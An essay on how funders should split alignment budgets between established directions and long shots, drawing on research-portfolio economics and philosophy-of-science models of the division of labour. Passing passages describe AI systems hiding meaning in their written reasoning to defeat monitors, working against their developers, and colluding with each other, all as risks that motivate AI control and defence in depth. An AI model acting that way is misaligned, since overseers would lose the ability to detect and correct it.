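# Funding exploratory alignment research: can money surface approaches nobody has yet conceived?

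## The funding choice, the funders and the mechanisms

A funder of AI alignment research with a fixed budget can add a tenth team to a direction that already looks promising, or pay someone to explore a direction nobody has tried. The tenth team will very likely produce something useful, and the funder can roughly predict what. The person exploring will most likely find nothing, but might find an approach that none of the nine existing teams would have reached. Most funders do some of both. They have to decide how to split the budget, and whether funding can lead to unexpected approaches at all or only to more of what people already know how to do.

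Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. The problem exists because developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They train a large neural network on examples and feedback, and what it learns mostly, though not always, matches their intentions. The 2025 *Request for Proposals* from Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic grantmaker, observed that developers had so far failed to build models that reliably follow their safety specifications, and that most current techniques depend on the AI being unable to outsmart the people overseeing it. AI safety is a broader label that also covers misuse by criminals, laws and standards, and the training of new researchers. Most published funding figures are for AI safety as a whole, so they do not show how much alignment research receives.

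A research direction, or agenda, is a line of work with its own central idea and methods that several people can pursue. One example is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out, piece by piece, what computations a neural network performs. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of events, grants and papers from 2005 to mid-2026, dates the start of this direction to "Circuits", a March 2020 article. A rough keyword count in the same dataset gives 34 papers on mechanistic interpretability for 2020 and 657 for 2025.

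Targeted funding supports research directions the funder has named in advance. In its 2026 call on trustworthy AI, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences judges proposals partly by their fit with its research agenda, and it lists "we will explore…" as an example of the vague methods that make a proposal uncompetitive. Exploratory funding leaves the approach open, in the hope that someone finds a new one. For example, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* includes $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, an independent researcher, without naming a specific project.

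A research direction counts as surprising if funders and laboratories had not included it in their published priorities before it appeared, and others then took it up. AI control is probably an example. Control researchers design monitoring and restrictions to stop a model from doing damage even if it is working against its developers. The nonprofit Redwood Research had a formal control agenda by 2023, and in 2025 Open Philanthropy starred control evaluations as a favourite topic. Whether control qualifies as surprising depends on what funders were listing before 2023.

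A heterodox research direction rests on assumptions that most researchers in the field do not share, but it need not be surprising. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, was near the centre of a tiny field in 2013, but it is heterodox now that most alignment researchers experiment on language models. A funder can support a heterodox direction for ten years without the work leading to a new one.

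A funder's portfolio is the set of projects it supports, judged as a whole. Projects in a portfolio are correlated when they tend to fail together because they share an assumption. Suppose ten teams each build a different monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If later models learn to hide meaning in that text, all ten monitors fail at once, and funding ten teams has protected the funder against this failure no better than funding one.

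### What a funder can pay for

The most familiar mechanism is the project grant, in which an applicant describes a piece of work and the funder pays salaries and expenses until it is finished. Projects typically last six months to two years under Open Philanthropy's 2025 terms. Applicants need an idea before they apply, so someone who has only a hunch that the field is missing something will struggle to write a proposal.

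Multi-year support of a person reverses that order. The funder picks someone whose judgement it trusts, pays them for several years and lets them choose the problem. The grant to Wentworth comes close, as do the grants of $230,000 for David Lorell and $202,000 for James Payor in the same announcement, since the stated purpose of each is general support of that person's research. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends its grants round by round, which falls well short of promising five years' salary. Start-up money for a new professor's laboratory, which Open Philanthropy also offered in 2025, is a similar kind of support.

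Funders often find applicants by publishing a call. In an open call, they invite proposals for any project within a broad aim, and in a specified call, they invite proposals on listed topics. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, takes general applications from individuals and new projects, for grants of $5,000 to $200,000. Schmidt Sciences' call is specified, as was Open Philanthropy's in 2025, although one of Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas was for entirely new agendas. Many calls fall between the two types. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits on its model-training service and lists directions it finds promising, but describes the list as "non-exhaustive on purpose".

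With a prize, the funder pays after the work is done, to whoever best meets a stated test. The funder needs no opinion about methods, and a stranger can win. But contestants bear the expense of failing, and somebody has to write the test before anyone has seen the winning approach, which is awkward when the aim is an approach nobody has conceived. The contests that Open Philanthropy pointed its applicants towards in 2025 had fairly concrete targets: a competition for safety benchmarks, and a UK government bounty for new evaluations and for the software that lets a model act as an agent.

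Fellowships buy a person's time for some months, usually with mentoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) gives the terms of a typical one. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support and mentorship from OpenAI staff between 14 September 2026 and 5 February 2027. OpenAI names priority areas such as robustness and the oversight of AI agents, and expects each fellow to finish with a paper, benchmark, dataset or similar output. Under five months is not long in which to have a new idea, test it and write it up, so a fellowship like this probably suits people who arrive with the idea already. An incubator does a similar job for founders, helping them start an organisation where a fellowship helps them start a project. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives, is of this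 kind. (Coefficient Giving is the name Open Philanthropy took in November 2025.)

In regranting, a funder gives other people a budget to allocate. On Manifund, an online platform founded in 2023, the regrantors decide independently and in public, and money can move within days. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process, short for "simulation process", is a more elaborate way to delegate:

- Each of twelve evaluators draws a curve for every application, showing how much good another dollar would do after the applicant has already received a given amount.
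- The funder, the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, draws similar curves for how much he wants to defer to each evaluator.
- Software simulates many ways of dividing the money among the evaluators, and Tallinn makes final adjustments.

The 2025 results depended a good deal on who controlled the budget. The main panel had six evaluators, and a "freedom"-themed panel had three. The fund had expected the freedom panel to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but it recommended $13.99 million, nearly as much as the main panel's $14.97 million. PIBBSS, a group that brings researchers from other sciences into alignment, received $1,002,000 through the freedom panel and $12,000 through the main one. Some of that gap may arise because an applicant already funded by one panel needs less from the next. Even so, the choice of evaluators seems to determine much of what gets funded. Coefficient Giving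 regrants at scale only where it sees a distinctive case for doing so, and its chief executive doubts that moving grantmaking staff onto a grantee's payroll saves much.

An AI company can also assign its own staff to exploratory research. Nobody has to apply, and the researchers get the most capable models and far more computing power than a university could offer. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that OpenAI devotes much of its internal effort to methods that keep pace with growing capabilities, and that it looks to independent teams for "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas" that may not fit any one organisation's roadmap. But the company can easily take staff off the work. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 with a promise of 20% of its computing power over four years, and disbanded the team in May 2024.

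### Who pays, in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its giving to technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The rise came from the 2025 call and a judgement that funding and talent had replaced a shortage of useful research paradigms as the main bottleneck. Individual grants can be very large. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended to all its applicants in 2025.

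Governments have also become substantial funders, often jointly with companies and charities. The clearest example is the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at £27 million for some 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that the Canadian research institute CIFAR added $1 million for four projects. The February announcement promised a second round for the summer, but the AI Security Institute now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, according to its page for the fund, *The Alignment Project*.

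AI companies' gifts to outsiders are small by comparison. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropies in late 2023, has a little over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Google DeepMind and Google.org joined Schmidt Sciences and others in a 2026 funding call on risks from large numbers of interacting AI agents, with grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million (University at Albany, *Schmidt Sciences and Others*). The companies' spending on their own alignment staff may well be the largest expense in the field. OpenAI describes its internal investment as heavy but gives no figure.

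The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, could change how much funding is available. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) compares the foundation's promise of at least $1 billion in 2026, across all causes, with the $7.6 million it gave away in 2024. Zaremba says in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants for what he calls AI resilience. This covers four areas: the safety of AI models, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. He does not say how much each will receive.

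The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, is the most convenient source on the smaller funds. Its numbers cover all of AI safety, and its compiler describes many of them as best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy (advises large donors) | $60M | not given | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 89 | $30M |
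| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | not given | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | 234 | $6M |

The bulletin puts the Long-Term Future Fund at about $3 million but notes that the fund has not published a payout report for a long time. Manifund's grants average roughly $26,000 and Schmidt Sciences' roughly $370,000, so the two are funding very different things regardless of topic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure includes some work unrelated to alignment, such as $1.5 million for SecureDNA, a biosecurity project.

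There is no reliable total for alignment funding, partly because the figure depends heavily on how alignment is defined. The bulletin puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding at about $400 million in 2025, while Coefficient Giving reports $157 million for technical work. The bulletin forecasts that this funding will reach $1 billion in 2026, but Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned in a March letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically this year. Adding up announcements counts the same dollars twice, because funders give to one another's funds and to the same grantees. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of one research nonprofit. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's similarly imprecise estimate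 that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020.

*A genealogy of AI safety* makes the most ambitious attempt at a count, about $764 million in itemised grants since 2005, and concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands. The dataset has $335 million from all funders for 2024 to mid-2026, most of it from governments and other newer sources, yet Coefficient Giving's technical grants alone come to $203 million for 2024 and 2025. The government total also includes large programmes, such as the UK institute's original taskforce, which are not ordinary grants to outside researchers.

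The donors' fortunes are also correlated. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to the value of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation and donors who work at those companies clearly are. A crash in that value would shrink several of these budgets at once.

### Why the question is hard to study

Funders of exploratory research can only compare funding mechanisms by what each has produced before. They cannot compare proposals by the value of what each will find, as they might compare two plans for a better benchmark, because nobody has conceived the approaches yet. When the goal is to find new approaches, even excellent work on a known direction does not count as a success.

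The past record is hard to interpret because grants get publicised when they succeed. Coefficient Giving's letter describes its first $250,000 grant, in 2019, to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. MATS now takes around 100 people per cohort. Estimating the odds of such success would require knowing how many other student side projects got similar money and failed. MATS's growth also does not by itself show that anyone there found a new research direction, since it is a training programme.

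Grant records also miss much of the money. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, but the field received about 37 times more research attention than that sum would predict. The most likely explanation is that companies funded much of this work through salaries, which grants databases don't record. Research directions are also sometimes renamed. The last recorded event for reward modelling, in which a system learns from human judgements what to aim for, was in 2017, but the method continued to be used under another name and is a standard way of training language models. A search for the original name would wrongly suggest that this very successful direction had led nowhere.

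A grant's counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it, is also hard to measure. A researcher who found something new with a grant might have found it on a university salary, or a rival might have published it six months later. Measuring the effect requires either a comparison group, which alignment funders have rarely had, or a reconstruction of who was paying whom when the idea first appeared. Long delays before results make both harder. Open Philanthropy noted in its 2025 call that fundamental research often needs many years or even decades to yield usable techniques, and most of the money described here is less than two years old. Older sciences have longer records and, in a few cases, experiments on how funders choose.

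## How much of a budget should go to long shots: the arithmetic of research portfolios

A funder that ranks proposals by quality and pays for the top ten may not get the best combination of projects. If it needs one approach to work and has little use for a second, it should pick the set with the highest chance that at least one project succeeds. That chance depends heavily on whether the projects would fail together, which a ranking by average quality doesn't measure. Economists worked out much of the theory between the late 1950s and the early 1980s, with fighter aircraft, industrial processes and synthetic fuel in mind.

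### Several attempts at once

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, written for the research organisation RAND, Nelson (1959) modelled when the US Air Force should develop competing designs side by side. He concluded that this makes most sense when the technical advance is large, nobody can tell which design is best, and a prototype is cheap compared with the whole system.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts a worked example from Nelson's 1961 article. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and testing it shows whether the design is good or poor. A good design, which has probability 0.4, takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. With a single prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. A second prototype lowers the chance of having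 only poor designs from 0.6 to 0.36, which reduces the expected total to $88 million and 50.8 months. A third adds nearly $3 million to the expected cost and saves about four months. Nelson assumed that a month's delay costs $1 million, which makes three the best number.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. If the Air Force builds one prototype, moves to a second if the first is poor, and goes on to a third if necessary, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months, so running projects in parallel mostly saves time.

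Scherer also simulated trials with a 1% chance of success each, which is closer to exploratory research. Each trial cost $1,000, and a success brought in $25,000 a year. If all the trials had to run in the first year, the most profitable plan was to run 108, with a 66% chance of at least one success. If they could be spread over four years and stopped at the first success, the most profitable plan allowed for up to 264, with a 93% chance. Most of the extra profit came from adding a second round, and the third and fourth rounds added little.

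In the most famous real case, the atomic bomb, the US authorities were backing five ways of producing fissionable material in 1942, each expected to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, the experts' ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuge separation was among the favourites in December 1941, but the authorities cancelled its production plant eleven months later. This is good evidence that experts struggle to pick the winner from a list, but weaker evidence about finding approaches missing from the list, since physicists could already name all five.

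### Which option to try first

A funder that can wait for results has to decide what to try first. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a general version of this problem. His example is an organisation considering two technologies for making the same product more cheaply, of which it will end up using only one.

- Alpha costs 15 to research and takes one period. It saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability.
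- Omega costs 20 and takes two periods. It saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing.

At an interest rate of 10% per period, researching only alpha is worth 55.5 and researching only omega is worth 19.7. The best plan still starts with omega, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker, better on average and less risky. If omega works, the organisation stops without paying for alpha, and if omega fails, it can still research alpha. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. The gap is under 1%, so the order matters little in this case.

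Weitzman's general rule, which he calls Pandora's Rule, treats each option as a closed box with a fee for opening it. A box's reservation price is the value of a prize already in hand that would leave the searcher indifferent between stopping there and paying to open the box. The searcher opens the box with the highest reservation price first, and stops once the best prize found so far exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed. In the example, omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's is about 56.

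Of a box's possible outcomes, only the good ones affect its reservation price, because a searcher who finds a bad prize can fall back on something better. The more extreme the good outcomes are, the higher the price, so an option with high variance can be worth exploring early despite a low average. If a project costs *c* and yields a prize *R* with probability *p*, its reservation price (ignoring delays) is *R* − *c*/*p*. Take two projects that each cost 1. One has a 50% chance of a prize of 10, and the other has a 5% chance of a prize of 100. Both have an expected net gain of 4, but their reservation prices are 8 and 80.

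If all the prizes are the same size, Weitzman's rule tells the searcher to start with the option that has the highest chance of success per dollar. A low chance of success never counts in an option's favor. A funder who uses Weitzman to defend a long shot therefore has to believe that its success would be worth far more than success in a known direction, perhaps because the method would keep working on systems much more capable than people. That may be true of some long shots, but the funder needs to make the case for each one.

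### Ten grants

Another argument for long shots works even if every success is equally valuable. It depends on correlation, which Weitzman's model assumes away. The following example uses made-up numbers to keep the sums simple.

A funder has ten grants to give. Projects in the known direction all rely on one assumption, which is true with probability 0.5. If it is true, each project succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If it is false, they all fail. So each known project has a 10% chance overall. Long shots succeed with a lower probability *q*, and each is independent of everything else. If the funder gives *k* grants to the known direction and the rest to long shots, the chance of at least one success is

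1 − (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ᵏ) × (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

The first factor is the chance that every known project fails, and the second is the chance that every long shot fails. The table gives the result for four ways of splitting the grants.

| Known projects / long shots | *q* = 1% | *q* = 3% | *q* = 5% | *q* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| 8 / 2 | 0.428 | 0.451 | 0.473 | 0.527 |
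| 5 / 5 | 0.369 | 0.430 | 0.486 | 0.608 |
| 0 / 10 | 0.096 | 0.263 | 0.401 | 0.651 |

If each long shot has a 3% chance of success, the best split of the ten grants is eight for the known direction and two for long shots. At 5%, it is five and five. The tenth grant in the known direction matters only if the other nine projects have failed, and nine failures are strong evidence that the shared assumption is false. They lower the probability that it is true from 0.5 to about 0.12, which lowers the tenth project's chance of success from 10% to about 2.4%. A 3% long shot is better than the tenth project and slightly better than the ninth (2.9%), but worse than the eighth (3.5%). Likewise, a 5% long shot is better than the sixth known project (4.9%) but worse than the fifth (5.8%).

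This result depends entirely on the correlation between the known projects. If each had the same 10% chance but were independent, ten of them would have a 0.651 chance of producing at least one success, and replacing any of them with a 3% or 5% long shot would lower that chance. A funder can also diversify without long shots. Suppose a second known direction is as good as the first and rests on a separate assumption. Five grants to each give a 0.559 chance of at least one success, which beats every mix of the first direction with 5% long shots. That would be sensible diversification, but it could easily produce no new approach.

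Nobody can measure *q*, which is the more awkward problem. If it is 5% rather than 3%, the best number of long shots is five rather than two. Among 100 past long shots, a 3% rate would produce three successes on average and a 5% rate five, but luck could easily change either number by two. Telling the rates apart would take several hundred long shots with known outcomes, all similar enough to the next one to be a fair guide. The 0.5 for the shared assumption is also a guess.

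Small mistakes about *q* do fairly little harm, but larger ones matter more. A funder who plans for 5% and picks the even split gets 0.430 instead of 0.451 if the true value is 3%, and 0.369 instead of 0.446 if it is 1%.

Real long shots may also be less independent than the ones in the example. Scherer notes that an organisation running several trials may favour certain broad technical approaches, so its trials cluster around them. If a panel picks five strange-looking projects because of one shared hunch, it has made something closer to one bet than five.

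### Whether one success is enough

The calculations so far assume that a second success is worth nothing. Weitzman's rule makes a similar assumption, since the searcher keeps only the best prize. Olszewski and Weber, in *A More General Pandora Rule?*, note that Weitzman's rule does not cover cases where the payoff depends on all the prizes found.

Alignment may well be such a case. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, favour defence in depth, which means combining several techniques so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. They argue against looking for a single dependable technique because, in their view, none is reliable enough when the possible harm is catastrophic. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, the probability that all of them fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if their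 failures are perfectly correlated.

Dung and Mai then check seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as AI systems colluding with each other. Three techniques that fit easily into current training methods share almost all their weaknesses, and six of the seven are vulnerable if a model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way. They call this analysis exploratory, and it rests on their reading of the literature, with no new experiments. They conclude that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

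In the ten-grant example, changing how many successes the funder needs can reverse the answer. If it needs two, and both can come from the same direction, ten known projects give a 0.312 chance, while an even split between known projects and long shots with a 5% chance each gives only 0.193. But if the two successes must rest on different assumptions, as defence in depth requires, ten known projects have no chance and the even split has a 0.091 chance. A funder that wants defence in depth therefore has a stronger reason to spread its money than one seeking a single solution, although its chance of getting what it needs is much lower.

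### Deadlines

A deadline favours running more projects at once, but fewer of the kind that pay off only after a long series of attempts. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* recommends running more projects in parallel when time is important, and spending faster on each one. Weitzman expected a binding deadline to push the searcher towards less risky options, because it works much like a limit on how many boxes the searcher can open. In his example, an organisation with time for only one technology should choose alpha.

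Limited time especially reduces the value of long shots that need years of follow-up. Suppose a long shot has a 5% chance of eventually working, and a 50% chance that the follow-up will be finished before it is needed. Its chance of working in time is then 2.5%. If the known projects are quick enough to be unaffected, the best number of long shots falls from five to one. If the chance of finishing in time is only 40%, the best number is zero. People disagree about how much time alignment researchers have, which makes *q* harder to estimate.

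### Cheap early looks

Long shots become more attractive if the funder can pay for a small first stage and decide about the rest later. The right to stop or scale up after learning more has its own value, called option value. In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin argued that the US government, which was debating whether to launch a crash programme to make liquid fuel from coal, should instead have asked whether the technology looked promising enough to justify further study.

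Some invented numbers illustrate the two-stage model of Weitzman and colleagues. The first stage of a project costs 10, the second costs 100, and the average reward is 100. A funder who has to commit to both stages loses 10 on average and should refuse. But suppose the first stage reveals whether the expected reward is 160 or 40, with equal probability. The funder can pay 10 to find out, continue if it is 160 for a further gain of 60, and stop if it is 40. That plan is worth −10 + 0.5 × 60 = 20. Half the time, the 10 will look wasted afterwards. They stress that it wasn't, because the project was worth starting only with the option to stop.

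Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, extended the idea to projects that a funder can review continuously. Their example is a seismic test before drilling for oil, which is cheap and can show that a field is worth drilling even if it looks unprofitable on average. They found that greater uncertainty lowers the expected benefit a project needs to deserve more money. In their main model, a project is worth continuing even with an expected benefit of zero if the standard deviation of the benefit is more than about 1.25 times the remaining cost. They assume that benefits follow a normal distribution and that uncertainty shrinks in step with the money left to spend.

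In the example of the ten grants, suppose that a first look at a long shot costs a quarter of a grant, and that one long shot in five looks good enough to receive the other three quarters. Each long shot then costs 0.4 of a grant on average, so the money for five full grants covers about twelve long shots. If the funder never rejects an idea that would have worked, the chance of at least one success from five known projects and twelve long shots, each with a 5% chance, is 0.641, up from 0.486.

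That improvement depends entirely on the first look being informative. Engineers can fly a prototype aircraft, and a seismic test can show whether there is oil-bearing rock. But six months of work on a new theory of how to align AI systems may leave a reviewer about as unsure as before, in which case staging the grant saves nothing. Ideas that researchers can test quickly on existing models probably have much more option value than ideas that depend on models that don't exist yet.

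### The chance that the next project is something new

All these models start with a list of options. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* defends this by observing that many possible strategies for attacking a scientific problem are public knowledge. An exploratory funder hopes for something that is not on the list, so it wants to know how often its grants turn up something new.

A statistical tool called the Good–Turing estimate can roughly estimate the chance that the next item will be of an unseen kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of items seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If we take each item out of the collection in turn, its kind will be missing from the rest only when it was the sole example. The share of such items is therefore a fair guess at how often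 a new item will be of an unseen kind.

Suppose a funder has made 40 exploratory grants and sorts them by research direction. One direction has 20 grants, three others have nine, five and two, and four more have one each. The estimated chance that the next grant will be in a new direction is 4/40, or 10%.

But the estimate depends on what the reviewer counts as a separate direction. A strict reviewer might treat three of the four single grants as variations on the largest direction, which lowers the estimate to 1/40, or 2.5%. A more generous reviewer of the same grants might divide the 20 in the largest direction by method, find eight more one-offs, and get 12/40, or 30%. A funder that wants to look adventurous therefore has a reason to prefer fine divisions. Comparisons between two programmes would be fairer if outsiders fixed the categories before anyone sorted the grants, but the percentages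 would still depend on the outsiders' choices.

The estimate also assumes that the next grant comes from the same process as the earlier ones, so a new call or a new panel of reviewers can make it useless. It measures how often grants open new directions, not how often those directions work. If 10% of exploratory grants open a new direction and one in ten of those directions works, 1% of the grants lead to a direction that works. That is below the chance of about 2.4% that a long shot needs to deserve even one place in the ten-grant example.

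## Why researchers crowd into the same directions, and which incentives spread them out

A funder can work out a good split between known directions and long shots and still not get it, because researchers decide what to work on and what to propose. If each picks the direction most likely to succeed, they all pick the same one. Since 1990, philosophers of science have modelled how a research community spreads its effort. Economists have worked on the closely related problem of how to pay someone to try a method that will probably fail.

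### A race with one prize

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Kitcher imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or they can guess and build models by hand. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use them. In Kitcher's story only model-building would have worked, so the chemists have not found the structure.

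A made-up example shows how crowding can lower the chance of finding the structure. Suppose there are 20 chemists and at most one of the methods can work. With enough chemists, X-rays have a 60% chance of revealing the structure and model-building has a 30% chance. Each extra chemist helps, but less than the one before. If *n* chemists use a method whose maximum chance is *p*, its chance of success is *p*(1 − e^(−0.2*n*)), one of the two forms Kitcher considered.

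| Chemists on X-rays / model-building | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|
| 20 / 0 | 0.589 |
| 15 / 5 | 0.760 |
| 12 / 8 | 0.785 |

The best split is 12 chemists using X-rays and 8 building models, but a chemist who only wants to use the better method has no reason to leave X-rays. A prize for the discovery can give chemists a reason to switch. If everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win, each of the 20 X-ray chemists has a 2.9% chance of the prize, and the first to switch to model-building would have a 5.4% chance. Others follow until the split is 15 and 5, where nobody gains by moving. Chemists competing for the prize therefore get close to the best split without anyone directing them.

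Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He treats the rule as a way of allocating effort among research programmes, and argues that it suits cases where a second discovery of the same thing adds little. Under the rule, each researcher's expected credit falls as more people crowd into a popular method. A funder who paid for competent work whatever the outcome would remove this incentive to spread out.

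Competition is less effective at spreading researchers out if a method needs a critical mass. Suppose 100 chemists all use X-rays, and either method needs 20 people to reach its full chance of success, with the first few adding very little. By Kitcher's formula for this case, each chemist has a 0.6% chance of the prize, and one who switched to model-building alone would have about 0.2%. So nobody switches, even though moving 20 people would raise the community's chance of success from 60% to 90%. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory whose director can take everyone along. Five chemists who moved together would gain by it, since each would have about a 0.9% chance. This is a reason for funders to put a small team, rather than one person, into a neglected direction.

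But Kitcher's chemists already know both methods. On the usual view, as Rubin and Schneider (2020) describe it in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, the priority rule spreads labour across "pre-existing research programs". Kitcher's historical example also involves an existing idea. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift when geophysicists seemed to have shown it was impossible. Their persistence turned out to be useful, but Alfred Wegener had already proposed the theory.

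### Searching a hidden landscape

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, came closer to the exploratory funder's problem by hiding the value of each approach until someone tries it. They represent a research topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is one approach, meaning a particular combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory, and similar approaches are close together. Most squares are worthless, but there are two hills, and the height of a square is the importance of what a scientist would learn there. Simulated scientists start on the worthless ground and explore by one of three rules:

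- Controls ignore everyone else and climb when they find rising ground.
- Followers prefer the best neighbouring square that someone has already visited.
- Mavericks prefer neighbouring squares that nobody has visited.

Mavericks did far better than the others. Four hundred of them visited 90% of the valuable squares within 200 steps, while 400 followers visited 17% in 1,000 steps. When Weisberg and Muldoon added ten mavericks to 400 followers, coverage rose to 28%, and they concluded that mavericks prompt followers to explore more. They recommended a few mavericks among many followers because they assumed mavericks are more expensive. The simulation did not include costs.

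Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, inspected the code and found serious mistakes. On flat ground, the controls stood still 98% of the time. A follower with nobody nearby would step to a new square, step back, and repeat this forever. Fixing the code changed the results for groups of ten a great deal:

| Rule | Found both peaks, original | Average steps, original | Found both peaks, corrected | Average steps, corrected |
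|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

The mavericks also did worse in the new simulations, and the errors in the other two rules can't explain why. Alexander and colleagues may have started the scientists in clusters, which would make it harder for a small group to find both hills. With 100 scientists, controls covered 67% of the valuable squares in 200 steps, against 37% for mavericks and 23% for followers. So on this landscape, scientists who ignored each other did better than those who deliberately avoided each other's work.

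The mavericks' supposed stimulating effect on followers also disappeared. A hundred followers covered 23% of the valuable squares by themselves and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them, so the mavericks accounted for the whole improvement. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced Weisberg and Muldoon's original results in another programming language, but also found that small changes to the scientists' rules can change the results considerably.

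Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, objected that real followers don't just repeat other people's work. After John Maynard Keynes published his *General Theory*, for example, the economist John Hicks built on it rather than repeating it. So in her simulation, "extractors" move to an untried approach close to someone else's best discovery, and "explorers" move as far as they can from what others have done. She also varied how far the simulated scientists could see and move.

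When scientists could see and move only one square, groups made up only of explorers did best for most of the search. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15% of the total value, compared with 8% for an even mix of explorers and extractors. Mixed groups did best when the range was three squares or more, because extractors could then notice a promising discovery and reach it. At a range of ten, adding explorers also made the results more predictable. But when scientists could see and reach the whole landscape, progress slowed again, apparently because the extractors all went to the higher hill and neglected the lower one.

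Thoma's result is the best surviving argument for a mixture of explorers and extractors, but it depends on other researchers being able to understand and use what explorers find. At a range of ten, extractors found more than four times as much value per person as explorers. A funder who compared the two by their individual results would stop paying the explorers, even though the group does better with them. Thoma suggests that explorers need special rewards, such as prestige or grants for novelty.

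Whether researchers should copy each other depends on the landscape. Alexander and colleagues also tried one in which the value of each scientific belief depends on several others. Copying other people's successful changes made progress much faster when similar sets of beliefs had related values, but made no difference to how well scientists did in the end when the values were unrelated. In a later model of this kind, the philosopher Wu found that a community does better if its members copy any approach better than their own rather than the best one known, because the community takes longer to settle on an approach. Alignment researchers don't know whether similar approaches in their field have related values.

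Like the portfolio models, these simulations start with a fixed set of options, so they can represent a new approach only as a square on the grid that no one has visited yet.

### When a funder decides who continues

The scientists in these simulations can go wherever they like, but real ones need money. Avin (2017), in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, added a central funder. Scientists work on a project until their grant runs out, share the result, and then apply again for a neighbouring project in competition with newcomers. Discoveries change the landscape, since repeating one is worth less and a major one can make a new area more valuable. Avin compared four ways of choosing whom to fund:

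- by the true value of each project, which a real funder could never know;
- by an estimate based on similar past projects, which represents peer review;
- by past funding, so that the original scientists continue and nobody new enters;
- by lottery.

In the model, funding with a random element produced significantly more valuable results than peer review on large landscapes. The model's reviewers can judge a project only by what others found nearby, so they favour proposals close to past successes. That does more harm when most of the landscape is unexplored. This is encouraging for a funder who wants new approaches, since a lottery doesn't require anyone to recognise them in advance.

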